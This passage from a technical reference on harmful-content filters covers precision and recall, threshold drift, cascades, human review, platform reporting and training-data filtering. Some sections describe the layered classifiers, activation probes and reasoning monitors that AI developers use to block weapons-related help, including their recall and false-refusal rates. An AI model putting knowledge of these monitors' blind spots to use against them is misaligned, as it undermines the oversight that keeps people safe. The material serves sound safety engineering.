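Both methods assume that future messages resemble the sample. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) shows how much the false positive rate at a fixed threshold can change between two similar sources. Karne set the thresholds of seven monitors so that each flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a log of real ChatGPT conversations. The same thresholds flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of harmless prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another log of people talking to chatbots. Thresholds set to flag 1%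 of the LMSYS prompts flagged 0.2% to 0.5% of the WildChat ones.

Karne had filtered both sets the same way, but they still differed. About 46% of the WildChat prompts were in English, compared with 79% of the LMSYS prompts, and 28% of the LMSYS prompts contained markers where someone had removed personal details.

A drift of this size matters when harmful messages are rare. If a filter has 40% recall and 1% of messages are harmful, its precision would be 29% at a false positive rate of 1%, 17% at 2.0% and 10% at 3.6%. An operator can watch for drift without labelling anything, because it raises the share of messages that the filter flags. A wave of real abuse would raise that share too, so someone has to read a sample of the newly flagged messages to tell which has happened.

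### Estimating recall when harm is rare

Precision is easy to check on a running service, because the operator only has to label a random sample of flagged messages. To measure recall, the operator also has to estimate how many harmful messages the filter let through, and those are scattered among far more harmless ones.

Wei and colleagues demonstrated the difficulty with a deliberately crude filter that flagged any comment containing one of ten words. They ran it on 1.7 million comments from Civil Comments, of which about 100,000 (5.9%) were toxic. The filter flagged 57,000 comments with a precision of 58%. It classified nearly 95% of all comments correctly, but its recall was only 33%.

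To estimate recall without labelling every comment, an operator can label one sample of flagged comments and another of comments the filter let through. In this case, 58% of the 57,000 flags were correct, which gives about 33,000 true positives. Of the 1.64 million comments the filter let through, 4.1% were toxic, or about 67,000. Recall is therefore 33,000 / (33,000 + 67,000), or 33%. If the 4.1% figure could be off by a fifth of its value in either direction, the recall estimate could be anywhere from 28.9% to 37.9%.

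By the standard formula, even that margin of error requires labelling about 2,200 randomly chosen unflagged comments. If only one unflagged comment in 1,000 were harmful, which Wei and colleagues consider more typical, the sample would need to be about 96,000.

They recommend stratified sampling to reduce the labeling work. A second classifier scores the unflagged comments and sorts them into groups of equal size. People label a few comments from each group, then label more from the groups where the answer is least certain. The operator multiplies each group's harmful share by that group's share of all unflagged comments and adds up the results. A poor second classifier makes the method less efficient but does not bias it, because people decide every label. In their simulations, the best version needed about half as many labels as a random sample.

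Sampling high-scoring messages more heavily can reduce the number of labels needed. As an invented example, suppose that 90% of unflagged messages are in a low-scoring group, where 0.1% are harmful, and 10% are in a high-scoring group, where 5% are harmful. Estimating the overall harmful share to within a fifth of its true value takes about 16,200 labels with random sampling across all unflagged messages, but about 7,000 if 43% of the labels go to the high-scoring group.

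### What the Digital Services Act now requires

Wei and colleagues argued that regulators should interpret the "accuracy" that platforms must report under the Digital Services Act as precision and recall. A platform with low precision is removing lawful speech, and one with low recall is leaving up illegal content, such as hate speech. A single summary figure doesn't show which error the platform is making.

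The rules have since moved in that direction. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) gives platforms a template with separate rows for accuracy, precision and recall for each type of moderation system. It applies to data from 1 July 2025, and the largest platforms had to publish their first reports in this form in early 2026. They must also break the figures down by official EU language, which could expose a filter that works well in English but badly in other languages.

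The instructions for these rows do not specify how to draw the sample or who should label it. They also call for recall "for automatically removed content". Taken literally, that makes no sense, because recall depends on the harmful content the system failed to remove. Platforms must explain their choice of indicators, but two platforms could still report recall figures that measure different things.

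TikTok's reports show the change and its limits. For the first half of 2025, before the template applied, TikTok (2025) announced an "accuracy rate" of 99.2%. For the second half, according to Social Media Today, it reported a precision of 97.6% for automated decisions and said its automated systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review. The 93.8% figure resembles recall but probably isn't, because a platform can count only the violating content that people or automated systems have found.

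*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines the first reports in the new format from the eight largest social media platforms in the EU and compares them with 630 million records of individual moderation decisions that the same platforms sent to a public database. Every platform had problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness, and some platforms' reports conflicted with their database records.

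## Two-stage filters and human review

A single filter with high recall usually raises too many false alarms when harm is rare. An operator can clear many of them by running a second, more precise filter on whatever the first one flags, and blocking only the messages that both flag. This is called a cascade. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces cascades to a 2001 method for detecting objects in images, in which a first layer that used little compute rejected the vast majority of negative examples and left the ambiguous ones to layers that used more.

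### The arithmetic of two stages

Suppose that 100,000 messages arrive and 1% of them are harmful. A cheap filter with a recall of 98% and a false positive rate of 10% reads them all. A precise filter reads only what the cheap one flags, and on those messages it has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. (These filters are invented.)

| | Harmful (1,000) | Harmless (99,000) | Precision |
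|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the cheap filter | 980 | 9,900 | 9% |
| Flagged by both filters | 882 | 495 | 64% |

The rates of the two stages multiply, so overall recall is 0.98 × 0.90, or about 88%, and the overall false positive rate is 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.5%. The precise filter has higher precision as a second stage because 9% of the messages it receives are harmful, instead of 1%. If it ran on all 100,000 messages with the same error rates, its precision would be only 15%.

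A cascade also saves compute. The precise filter runs on 10,880 messages instead of 100,000, so if it uses ten times as much compute per message as the first filter, the two together use about a fifth of what the precise filter would use on all the messages.

The precise second filter can lower recall but cannot raise it, because it never receives the 20 harmful messages that the first filter missed. Overall recall therefore cannot exceed 98%, which is why the first filter needs a low threshold. In this example, the second filter also clears 98 harmful messages that the first filter flagged, but it removes 9,405 false positives, or about 96 for each additional miss. So adding it is worthwhile unless a miss is more than about 96 times as bad as a false positive.

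### When both filters make the same mistakes

The 5% in the example is the second filter's false positive rate on harmless messages that the first filter has already flagged. Developers usually measure the false positive rate on harmless text in general, and the two rates can differ a lot.

If both filters tend to wrongly flag messages containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim", most of the precise second filter's false alarms will be among the messages that reach it. In the worst case, a second filter that wrongly flags 5% of all harmless messages raises all 4,950 of those false alarms on the 9,900 harmless messages in its queue. Its false positive rate there is 50%, and the precision of the cascade falls from 64% to 15%. The first filter then saves computing but removes none of the false alarms that the second would have raised alone.

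A cascade loses much less recall when both filters miss the same harmful messages. If the more precise second filter would also have missed the 20 harmful messages that the first filter missed, the cascade catches as many harmful messages as the second filter would alone.

### Flagging when either classifier flags

An operator who wants more recall can instead flag a message when either classifier flags it. If the same two filters make independent errors, the four possible rules compare as follows.

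| Rule | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap filter alone | 98% | 10% | 9% |
| Precise filter alone | 90% | 5% | 15% |
| Both must flag | 88.2% | 0.5% | 64% |
| Either may flag | 99.8% | 14.5% | 6.5% |

Compared with the cheap filter alone, the either-flags rule catches 18 more harmful messages and wrongly flags 4,455 more harmless ones, or about 250 extra false alarms for each extra catch. If the precise filter misses every harmful message that the cheap one misses, recall stays at 98% and the extra false alarms bring no benefit.

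In a two-stage filter, an operator can first run several classifiers that need little compute. If any of them flags a message, a more precise classifier makes the final decision. Using several classifiers in the first stage raises the maximum recall the filter can reach, and most of the first stage's false alarms lead only to a second check.

### A recall-first design

In *RAG-Safe*, Salinas-Medina and Liu (2026) tried to raise recall within a single moderation pipeline. They started from systems that look up similar labelled examples and show them to a language model, which decides whether to flag a text. These systems caught only 44% of the texts they should have flagged.

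RAG-Safe adds paraphrased examples close to the boundary between harmful and harmless, retrieves a more varied set of examples, and uses a decision rule that leans towards flagging. Recall rose to about 56% with both commercial and open-source components. A plain classifier without retrieval behaved similarly, so retrieval may not explain the result.

Accuracy stayed at about 66%. If it did not change at all, each additional harmful text caught came with one additional false alarm. That is a fair trade when half the texts are harmful, as in this test set, but if only 1% were harmful, the same change in error rates would add about 99 false alarms for each additional harmful text caught.

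The test set was also small, although Salinas-Medina and Liu kept each paraphrase on the same side of the train-test split as its original. If it contained 100 harmful texts, for example, a measured recall of 56% would be compatible with a true recall of about 46% to 66%. Even if 56% is accurate, it is low for a design that puts recall first, because a cascade with this system as its first stage would miss at least 44% of harmful texts.

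### Anthropic's staged classifiers

Anthropic uses classifiers to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where a miss could be catastrophic. It trains them on synthetic examples generated from a written set of rules called a constitution. The original system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a random sample of 5,000 conversations (about 19 more refusals) and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

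Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced the computation needed by adding a lightweight first stage. The system sends requests flagged by this stage to a second classifier instead of refusing them, so many more first-stage false positives are acceptable.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the older design | Share of live requests refused |
|---|---|---|
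| Older design: separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads prompt and answer together | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe as first stage | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The first-stage model in the two-stage cascade costs about a third as much to run as the second and passes on about 10% of traffic. Part of the saving comes from a newer second-stage classifier, which cut the cost threefold on its own. The remaining changes, including staging, account for a further factor of about 1.8.

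The final version replaces the first-stage model with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to Claude's internal activity as it writes. The probe adds almost no computation, because Claude has to compute that activity anyway. In a trial on live traffic in December 2025, the probe escalated 5.5% of requests and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal, or about one in 110 of those escalated. The system averages the scores of the probe and the second classifier with nearly equal weights, so the second classifier does not simply overrule the probe.

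Cunningham and colleagues compare the system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025. But their own version of the older design refused 0.073% of live requests, so the fairer comparison shows a drop of about a third. Some of the refusals were presumably correct, so the system wrongly refused at most 5 in 10,000 requests. The refusal rate does not measure recall.

The probe also helped because it made different mistakes from the other classifiers. On about 7,000 test exchanges, its scores correlated less with the second-stage classifier's scores than a small conventional classifier's did. Averaging the probe's scores with the second-stage classifier's stopped more harmful answers than averaging the small classifier's scores with them, and took less compute.

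### OpenAI's two-tier monitors

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a two-stage filter for biological risks. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, and a reasoning model then decides whether the content is dangerous enough to block.

| Tier | Task | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Separate biology from other subjects | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Separate dangerous biology from other biology | 83.8% | 64.7% |

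OpenAI deliberately favoured recall and warned that the system would sometimes block safe uses. Multiplying the two tiers' recalls gives about 80% for the whole cascade. This estimate is rough because the tiers had different test sets, and the monitor's test set included borderline cases and examples that an earlier version had missed. That selection also means the monitor's precision on live traffic could be much higher or lower than 64.7%.

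The design has since gained more first-tier classifiers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a conversation goes to the second tier if any of them flags it. This is the either-flags rule, used where false alarms do little harm. The card reports recall for the whole cascade on a deliberately difficult test set, but does not report precision.

| Subject | Prompts | Answers | Overall |
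|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

The overall figures probably count a conversation as caught if the monitor flags either the prompt or the answer. If so, and if the two checks missed conversations independently, overall recall would be about 99% for biology and 95% for cybersecurity. The actual figure for cybersecurity is less than one percentage point above the recall for answers alone, so the two checks must miss mostly the same conversations. For biology, OpenAI trains the model's own refusals separately from the classifiers so that the refusals and the classifiers are less likely to fail together.

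SecureBio, an outside nonprofit that studies biological risks, measured both error rates for models combined with their safeguards. It found that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2% of the requests it should have refused and 1% of the benign ones. GPT-6 Astra, whose results OpenAI published in September 2026, refused 82.9% and 4.7%. If one request in 10,000 were dangerous and these rates held, Astra would refuse about 2,200 more benign requests than Sol for each additional dangerous one. That may be reasonable when the danger is help with a biological weapon, though it would be far too many for a filter that blocks insults.

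### People as the last stage

On many platforms the last stage is human review, so the number of reviewers limits how much the filter can flag. The earlier example platform has 10 million messages a day, 1% of them harmful, and each reviewer checks 840 flagged messages per shift. It would need about 1,300 reviewers to check everything the first filter flags, or about 164 to check only what both filters flag. With 100 reviewers, it can check only 84,000 messages, or 0.84% of the total, so it must either raise a threshold until the queue fits or let software decide some cases alone.

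Human review is best reserved for cases where software is likely to make a costly mistake. Suppose a false positive costs 1, a miss costs 10 and a review costs 0.2. A message with probability p of being harmful costs 10p on average to let through and 1 − p to remove. It is worth reviewing only if both figures are above 0.2, which means p is between 2% and 80%. Software can let through everything below that range and remove everything above it. If the review queue is still too long, the operator can assign a higher cost to each review. Raising it to 0.5 narrows the range to between 5% and 50%.

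The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes a similar division of labour, in which models settle easy cases quickly and give reviewers reasons and relevant policy clauses for the hard ones. In Hu's tests, sending the half of the items with the least confident predictions to human reviewers cut the average error rate on the rest from 26% to 15%.

A language model can also shorten an existing review queue. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024) proposes this for user reports, most of which concern harmless content. The model removes items it classifies as harmless before a person sees them, so it needs a minimum recall. User appeals should not go back to the same model, which would probably repeat its mistake.

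Reviewers make mistakes too. If they confirm 90% of the harmful messages that both filters flagged and wrongly confirm 10% of the harmless ones, precision rises from 64% to 94%, but overall recall falls from 88% to 79%. If they tire and confirm only 80% of the harmful ones, recall falls to 71%. Reviewers probably miss more harmful messages when most of the queue is harmless, because someone who has cleared dozens in a row may stop reading carefully.

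Errors by moderators also distort the measurements. *Watch Your Language* (2023) compared language models' decisions with those of human moderators and found that 48% of the models' apparent false positives seemed to break the community's rules. If the same were true of a filter with a measured precision of 64%, its real precision would be about 81%.

### Learning when to escalate

Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, trained a small second model to predict when a language model's moderation decision is wrong. The language model answers "yes", "no", "inconclusive evidence" or "inconclusive definition". The second model combines the probabilities of these answers with the language model's stated confidence, and sends the decision to a person if it looks unreliable. The two inconclusive answers also show whether the case needs a senior reviewer because evidence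 is missing, or a change to the policy because a definition is unclear.

The researchers tested the method on 900 moderation decisions about English texts, of which the language model had got 150 wrong. With GPT-4o mini, the method sent 148 decisions to reviewers, who would have caught about 105 of the errors. The best simple confidence measure would have caught about 117, but it sent 331 decisions to reviewers, more than twice as many. (The numbers of errors caught are calculated from the published scores.)

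The reported cost savings are much too large. Bachar and colleagues give a cost of $127 for always trusting GPT-4o mini and $38 for their method. But their formula counts the benefit of each caught error twice, first by leaving the error out of the cost of mistakes and then by subtracting its value. They set the cost of a review at 0.64 times that of an error. If the benefit is counted once, the 45 remaining errors and 148 reviews cost as much as about 140 errors, only 7% less than leaving all 150 in place. With most of the other language models in this test, the reviews would have cost more than the errors they prevented.

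Escalating a decision to a reviewer is worthwhile only when the chance of an error exceeds the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. At the researchers' ratio, that chance must exceed 64%. If an error cost ten times as much as a review, which is plausible for threats or child safety, the same 148 reviews would cut the total cost by about 60%.

On a harder set of 1,500 short videos in 12 languages, the method reduced reviews sharply for some language models, but for the Qwen and Llama models it did about as well as the simple measures. Bachar and colleagues also assume that reviewers are always right and that every error costs the same, though they acknowledge that real costs vary with severity.

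### Graded actions

An operator can also respond to uncertainty with a milder action than removal, such as a warning. A warning does less damage than deletion if the message is harmless, but prevents less harm if it is toxic, so each action has its own threshold. The following example uses invented values, including 10 units of harm for a miss and 1 for wrongly removing a harmless message.

| Action | Cost if the message is harmless | Harm prevented if it is harmful | Cheapest when the probability of harm is |
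|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0% | Below 1.6% |
| Show a warning | 0.05 | 30% | 1.6% to 4.8% |
| Hide behind a click | 0.3 | 80% | 4.8% to 26% |
| Remove | 1 | 100% | Above 26% |

The operator should move to the next action when

p / (1 − p) > extra cost to a harmless message / (cost ratio × extra share of harm prevented)

If removal were the only option, the operator would remove messages above a threshold of 9%. With the milder actions available, the operator intervenes at 1.6% but removes a message only above 26%. The operator therefore acts on more of the harmful messages and removes fewer harmless ones. The thresholds work only if the filter's probabilities are calibrated.

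Delaying an answer is another mild action. In OpenAI's recent models, classifiers that read the model's internal activity can pause an answer while a separate check runs, and the answer resumes if the check finds nothing harmful. If the first stage raises a false alarm, the user then only has to wait briefly. OpenAI's actions against accounts also vary in severity, from extra monitoring to restricted access to a ban.

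A stricter filter can be tolerable if the action it triggers is milder. OpenAI reports that its cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models, and acknowledges that this inconveniences harmless users. In ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex, those users can retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

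## Social platforms and training data: how the choice differs

OpenAI accepted more false alarms from its cybersecurity safeguards to miss less. In January 2025, Meta did the opposite for the milder kinds of harmful post on Facebook and Instagram, accepting that it would miss more of them to reduce false alarms. Developers who filter training data must weigh the same two errors, but the effects appear later, in what the model can do.

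### Meta raises its thresholds

In December 2024, Meta was removing millions of items a day. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that one or two in ten of these removals may have been mistakes, excluding actions against large-scale spam. In January 2025, the company announced that automated detection would concentrate on illegal content and severe violations. For less severe violations, it would rely more on user reports before acting.

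Meta turned off error-prone automated systems until it could improve them. It raised the decision thresholds of others, and in some cases required several layers of review before a removal. On teenagers' accounts, it continued to hide milder content such as bullying without waiting for a report. In effect, Meta gives missed content more weight relative to false positives for severe harm and young users than for insults between adults.

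### Fewer mistakes and fewer removals

Meta reports that it halved its enforcement mistakes in the US between the last quarter of 2024 and the end of March 2025. Its next report, *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), puts the reduction at more than 75%.

Total removals also fell, from nearly 2.4 billion items to about 1.6 billion in the first quarter of 2025, according to Particle's news summary *Meta's Free-Expression Shift Slashes Content Takedowns as Harmful Posts Increase*. Social Media Today points out that a company that removes far less content will make fewer mistakes anyway.

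A rough calculation separates the two effects. Suppose that 15% of Meta's removals were wrong before the change, and that removals in the US fell by a third, as they did worldwide. For every 100 earlier removals, there would then be 67, of which 7.5 were wrong. Precision would have risen from 85% to about 89%, but correct removals would have fallen from 85 to 59, about 3.4 fewer for each mistake avoided.

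If the stricter thresholds caused that whole fall, the change would be worthwhile only for an operator who considers a wrong removal more than 3.4 times as bad as a miss. They probably did not cause all of it, because Meta also loosened its rules on hateful speech in January 2025, which allowed some posts it would previously have removed. A software bug also reduced removals of content from organised hate groups on Facebook, and the amount of spam varies from quarter to quarter.

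Meta later began to publish worldwide precision figures. *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives more than 90% for Facebook and more than 87% for Instagram. The *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives averages of about 91% and 92%, respectively, at the end of June 2026. These figures imply an error rate of about one in ten, which is at the better end of the estimate for December 2024, so it is unclear from them how much precision has improved outside the US.

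Meta also describes its mistakes as a share of everything people post (less than 0.1%) rather than a share of removals. People post hundreds of billions of items each quarter, so there could still be hundreds of millions of mistakes.

### What happened to harmful content

Precision does not count the harmful posts that stay up. Meta's nearest measure of these is prevalence, a term used differently elsewhere in this reference. Here it means the share of content views that are of violating content, after Meta has removed what it found. Prevalence can rise because filters miss more, people post more harmful content, or reviewers label more of a sample as violating.

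The published figures for violent and graphic content on Facebook illustrate all of these. The later figures come from Meta's 2026 enforcement report and its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

| Quarter | Share of views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and work to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for reviewers |
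| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection technology |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The share roughly tripled in a year and a half, but the higher thresholds explain only part of that. The clearest evidence of their effect comes from the second quarter of 2025, when Meta attributed another rise in violent content to its changes to reduce mistakes and said it had taken further measures in response. By Meta's account, then, reducing wrong removals let more harmful content through. The effect was small in absolute terms. Even if the thresholds caused the whole first-quarter increase, they added about 25 views of violent content per 100,000.

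Bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08% in the first quarter of 2025, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. According to the bullying page of Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, this figure includes only cases that reviewers can recognise without a deeper understanding of context, so it would barely change if higher thresholds let through more veiled harassment. Social Media Today reports that Meta's proactive detection of bullying fell by 20%, leaving Meta more reliant on users' reports.

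An outside count suggests a much larger increase for some targets. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* describes a report on abusive comments aimed at US lawmakers, which found that hateful comments rose from 6,900 to more than 30,000 after the policy change, and bullying comments from 15,700 to 39,900. These are counts, not shares of all comments, and the new administration that took office in January 2025 may have drawn more political comments of every kind.

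Better classifiers may have helped more than any change in threshold. Between the end of 2025 and mid-2026, nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% of views to 0.07–0.08%. Meta credits language models that found content its earlier systems had missed, and precision stayed at about 91%. However, Meta had said it would start using AI tools to measure prevalence in the same reports, so part of the fall could come from the new method.

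### A game-chat filter at 99.9% precision

Meta does not publish recall at different thresholds, but an older study of a filter for online games does. It gives an idea of how much recall a filter can lose when it is set for very high precision. *ToxBuster* (Yang, Maricar and colleagues, 2023) describes a small language model trained on about 195,000 lines of chat from two Ubisoft games. The model uses the earlier conversation as well as the current line. In its ordinary setting, it caught 84% of toxic lines with 83% precision, while Perspective caught 24%.

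For actual moderation, the researchers wanted high precision and accepted low recall, because human moderators are few and should spend their time on clear cases. They measured the recall for each category at three levels of precision:

| Category | 90% precision | 99% precision | 99.9% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 66.6% | 42.0% | 6.1% |
| Hate and harassment | 14.2% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Scams and ads | 8.8% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
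| Endangering minors | 7.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Other offensive text | 2.1% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Insults | 1.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Extremism | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Threats | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

At 99.9% precision, the filter missed at least 93% of every category. It missed almost all threats, which are among the most harmful things to miss.

Some of these misses are confusions between categories. The model often mixed up threats with hate and harassment, and labelling a threat as harassment counts as an error in the table. An operator who only needs to know whether a line is toxic would therefore get higher recall than the table shows. The figures for rare categories are also uncertain because they rest on few examples. The data from the first game contained 618 lines with threats, and the researchers kept only a fifth of their data for testing. To be 95% confident that a filter has at least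 99.9% precision, a tester needs about 3,000 flags with no mistakes.

Low recall on single lines matters less if the aim is to find abusive players, because one flagged line is enough. If a filter catches 6% of toxic lines and a player writes ten of them, it has a 46% chance of catching at least one, assuming its misses are independent. ToxBuster flagged 82% of the players reported for their chat during one week at 90% precision, and still flagged 41% at 99.9% precision.

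This overlap is closer to recall than to precision, since it is the share of reported players whom the filter flagged, but *Towards Detecting Contextual Real-Time Toxicity for In-Game Chat* (2023), a later paper on ToxBuster, treats it as a sign of high precision. At 90% precision on chat text, ToxBuster flagged 29% of all players, but only 5.5% of all players had chat reports against them. By these figures, about 15% of the flagged players had been reported for their chat. Many of the rest may also have been abusive, since players do not report all abuse.

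The same paper proposes automatic action only against players whom the filter has flagged and other players have reported. This is the rule that requires both filters to flag, with player reports as the second filter. It suits a game because a report from someone who was in the match is fairly independent of the classifier. By 2025, Ubisoft was using ToxBuster in production. Yang, Tullo and Rabbany (2025) report in *Unified Game Moderation* that it identified an average of 50 players per game per day whose behaviour deserved a penalty.

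### Thresholds that vendors leave to customers

A company that builds a product on another firm's language model often has to choose the threshold itself. Google's *Safety settings* describes how developers who use its Gemini models can set separate filter levels for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content and jailbreaks.

| Setting | What the filter blocks |
|---|---|
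| Off | Nothing |
| Block few | Content with a high probability of being unsafe |
| Block some | Content with a medium or high probability |
| Block most | Content with a low, medium or high probability |

Developers cannot switch off a separate set of protections against the worst harms, such as content that endangers children.

The default safety setting is now Off for Gemini 2.5 and later models. An earlier version of Google's documentation, *Safety setting*, gave the default as "Block some" for every category. Google explains the current default by saying that the models are already safe enough for most uses. This reasoning fits products where harmful output is rare, but it is weaker for a product whose users try to make the model misbehave. A developer who never looks at the settings will not have considered which case applies.

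Google does not publish the probabilities that correspond to each level, so a developer who has chosen a cost ratio cannot calculate which level to use. For example, at a cost ratio of 10 the threshold should be about 9%, but Google does not say whether 9% counts as "low" or "negligible". The developer has to test each level on labelled examples.

The filter also blocks content based on the probability that it is unsafe, not on how severe the harm would be. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" may get a higher probability than "The robot slashed me up", even though the second describes a worse injury. Setting a different threshold for each category only partly solves this, because threats and insults both fall under harassment, so a developer cannot set a stricter threshold for threats than for insults. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, which covers the version for business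 customers, describes a default method that considers both probability and severity. The filters are off by default for recent models in that version too.

### Why a wrongly removed document looks cheap

When a developer wrongly removes a web page from training data, the model loses one document among billions, and other pages probably contain the same facts. A filter that removes too much therefore looks almost harmless.

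The losses add up because a filter's mistakes are spread unevenly. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) measured how much African American Language remains in 12 collections of training text. One is C4, a large set of web pages whose makers deleted every page containing a word from a block list.

| | Before the block list | After | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All documents in C4 | 395 million | 365 million | 8% |
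| Documents classed as African American Language | 447,032 | 280,604 | 37% |

The block list removed about 166,000 documents in African American Language. That is only 0.04% of C4, but more than a third of the dialect's share. In RedPajama, another collection, 0.007% of documents were in the dialect.

More recent filters have the same tendency. Deas and colleagues tested 16 automated filters for language, toxicity and quality, and 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than the variety of English associated with white Americans. Filtering can also change which version of the dialect a model learns. Leaving out "is", as in "he running", was the most common feature of the dialect in C4 before the block list was applied and far less common afterwards.

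The document counts are rough because a classifier assigned the dialect. When speakers of African American Language checked samples from C4, they found the dialect's features in at most 45% of the documents, and the share varied with the classifier's confidence. Some of the removals were justified, because the block list took out many texts that the annotators considered inappropriate for a language model to produce. They still judged 29% of the remaining texts inappropriate, partly because writers had disguised the listed words with asterisks or odd spellings.

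Stranisci and colleagues found a similar pattern for mentions of transgender people. They examined sentences that at least one of four training-data filters had flagged. A list of sexual words flagged 77% of these sentences that mentioned transgender people and 49% of those that mentioned cisgender people. Qwen3Guard flagged 68% and 44%, respectively. A model could therefore learn less about transgender people and then have more of its answers about them blocked.

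The two annotators in that study weighed the harm of keeping each sentence against the harm of removing it, and would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that the training-data filters flagged. The sample favoured sentences on which the systems disagreed, so this percentage can't be applied to flagged sentences in general. It does suggest that the filters remove many borderline sentences that people would keep after weighing both harms.

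### What a model loses with toxic text

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on toxicity filtering. The researchers trained 28 language models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on differently filtered data. For the toxicity filters, they removed documents whose Perspective score was above a chosen threshold. The table shows how this affected the models' question answering, averaged over tests from seven areas that had little to do with toxicity.

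| Removed documents scoring above | Data left | Change in question-answering results |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
| 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |

Stricter filtering made the models produce less toxic text, but also made them worse at recognising toxicity. Models trained with the opposite filter, which removed the least toxic documents, recognised it best. A developer who filters strictly may therefore end up with a poor starting point for a guard model.

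Having less training data may not fully explain the lower question-answering results, because results improved slightly when Longpre and colleagues removed low-quality documents instead, even with only 46% of the data left. It also matters which documents a filter removes. The documents with high toxicity scores were longer than average and often better written, partly because books contain swearing and sex.

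The reduction in toxic output is less certain than it looks, because Perspective was used both to select the documents to remove and to score much of the models' output. If Perspective failed to detect a kind of veiled hate, that hate would stay in the training data and also go undetected in the output Perspective scored.

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) finds that language models are surprisingly resilient to low-quality training text, which is another reason to hesitate before removing doubtful documents. However, the paper is about quality, not toxicity.

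### Adding toxic text on purpose

A missed toxic document may do little damage, and may even help, if the developer corrects the model's behaviour after pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from raw text. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with about a billion parameters on clean web text plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They kept the amount of clean text the same and varied 4chan's share of the data from 0% to 25%.

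They then tried several ways to make the models less toxic. One was a prompt that asked for respectful answers. Another was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. A third was steering, which shifts the model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxicity while it writes. These are average toxicity scores from 0 to 100 for text written in response to ToxiGen prompts:

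| Treatment | Clean data only | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Without treatment, the model trained partly on 4chan data was more toxic than the model trained on clean data, but with every treatment in the table it was less toxic. The researchers think a model trained on enough toxic examples forms a more distinct internal representation of toxicity, which later training or steering can suppress without disturbing much else. With steering, the benefit peaked when about 10% of the training data came from 4chan and shrank at higher shares.

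The gap in the last row exaggerates the 4chan model's advantage, because the same strength of steering did more damage to its general ability to predict text. It is fairer to compare versions with similar damage. Medium steering of the 4chan model did slightly less damage than strong steering of the clean model, and the toxicity scores were 8.2 for the 4chan model and 19.8 for the clean one. On a second set of prompts, RealToxicityPrompts, the same two versions were about equal, at 14.3 and 13.3 respectively.

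The result comes from small models, again scored with Perspective. It also depends on the treatment staying in place. Anyone who downloads an open model can retrain it, which may undo the treatment and leave the model more toxic than one trained on clean data. For a developer who keeps control of the model, though, the experiment is a good argument for a light toxicity filter, since the toxic text it misses does little harm and the model can learn from it.

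Even removing all the harmful examples would not guarantee a harmless model. *No Safe Dose* (2026) trained image generators on datasets from which a classifier had removed every image it labelled unsafe. The generators still produced some unsafe images, probably because they could combine elements of images that were each safe. Filtering reduced the unsafe output with almost no loss of image quality, but later training eroded the benefit even when it used only safe images.

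### Removing dangerous knowledge

A model can put together an insult from harmless pieces more easily than it can detailed knowledge, so a strict filter is more useful against, say, instructions for growing a pathogen than against insults. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) deliberately filtered too broadly, removing harmless text so as to miss as little harmful text as possible. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and tested them on biology questions used as a proxy for knowledge useful in making weapons.

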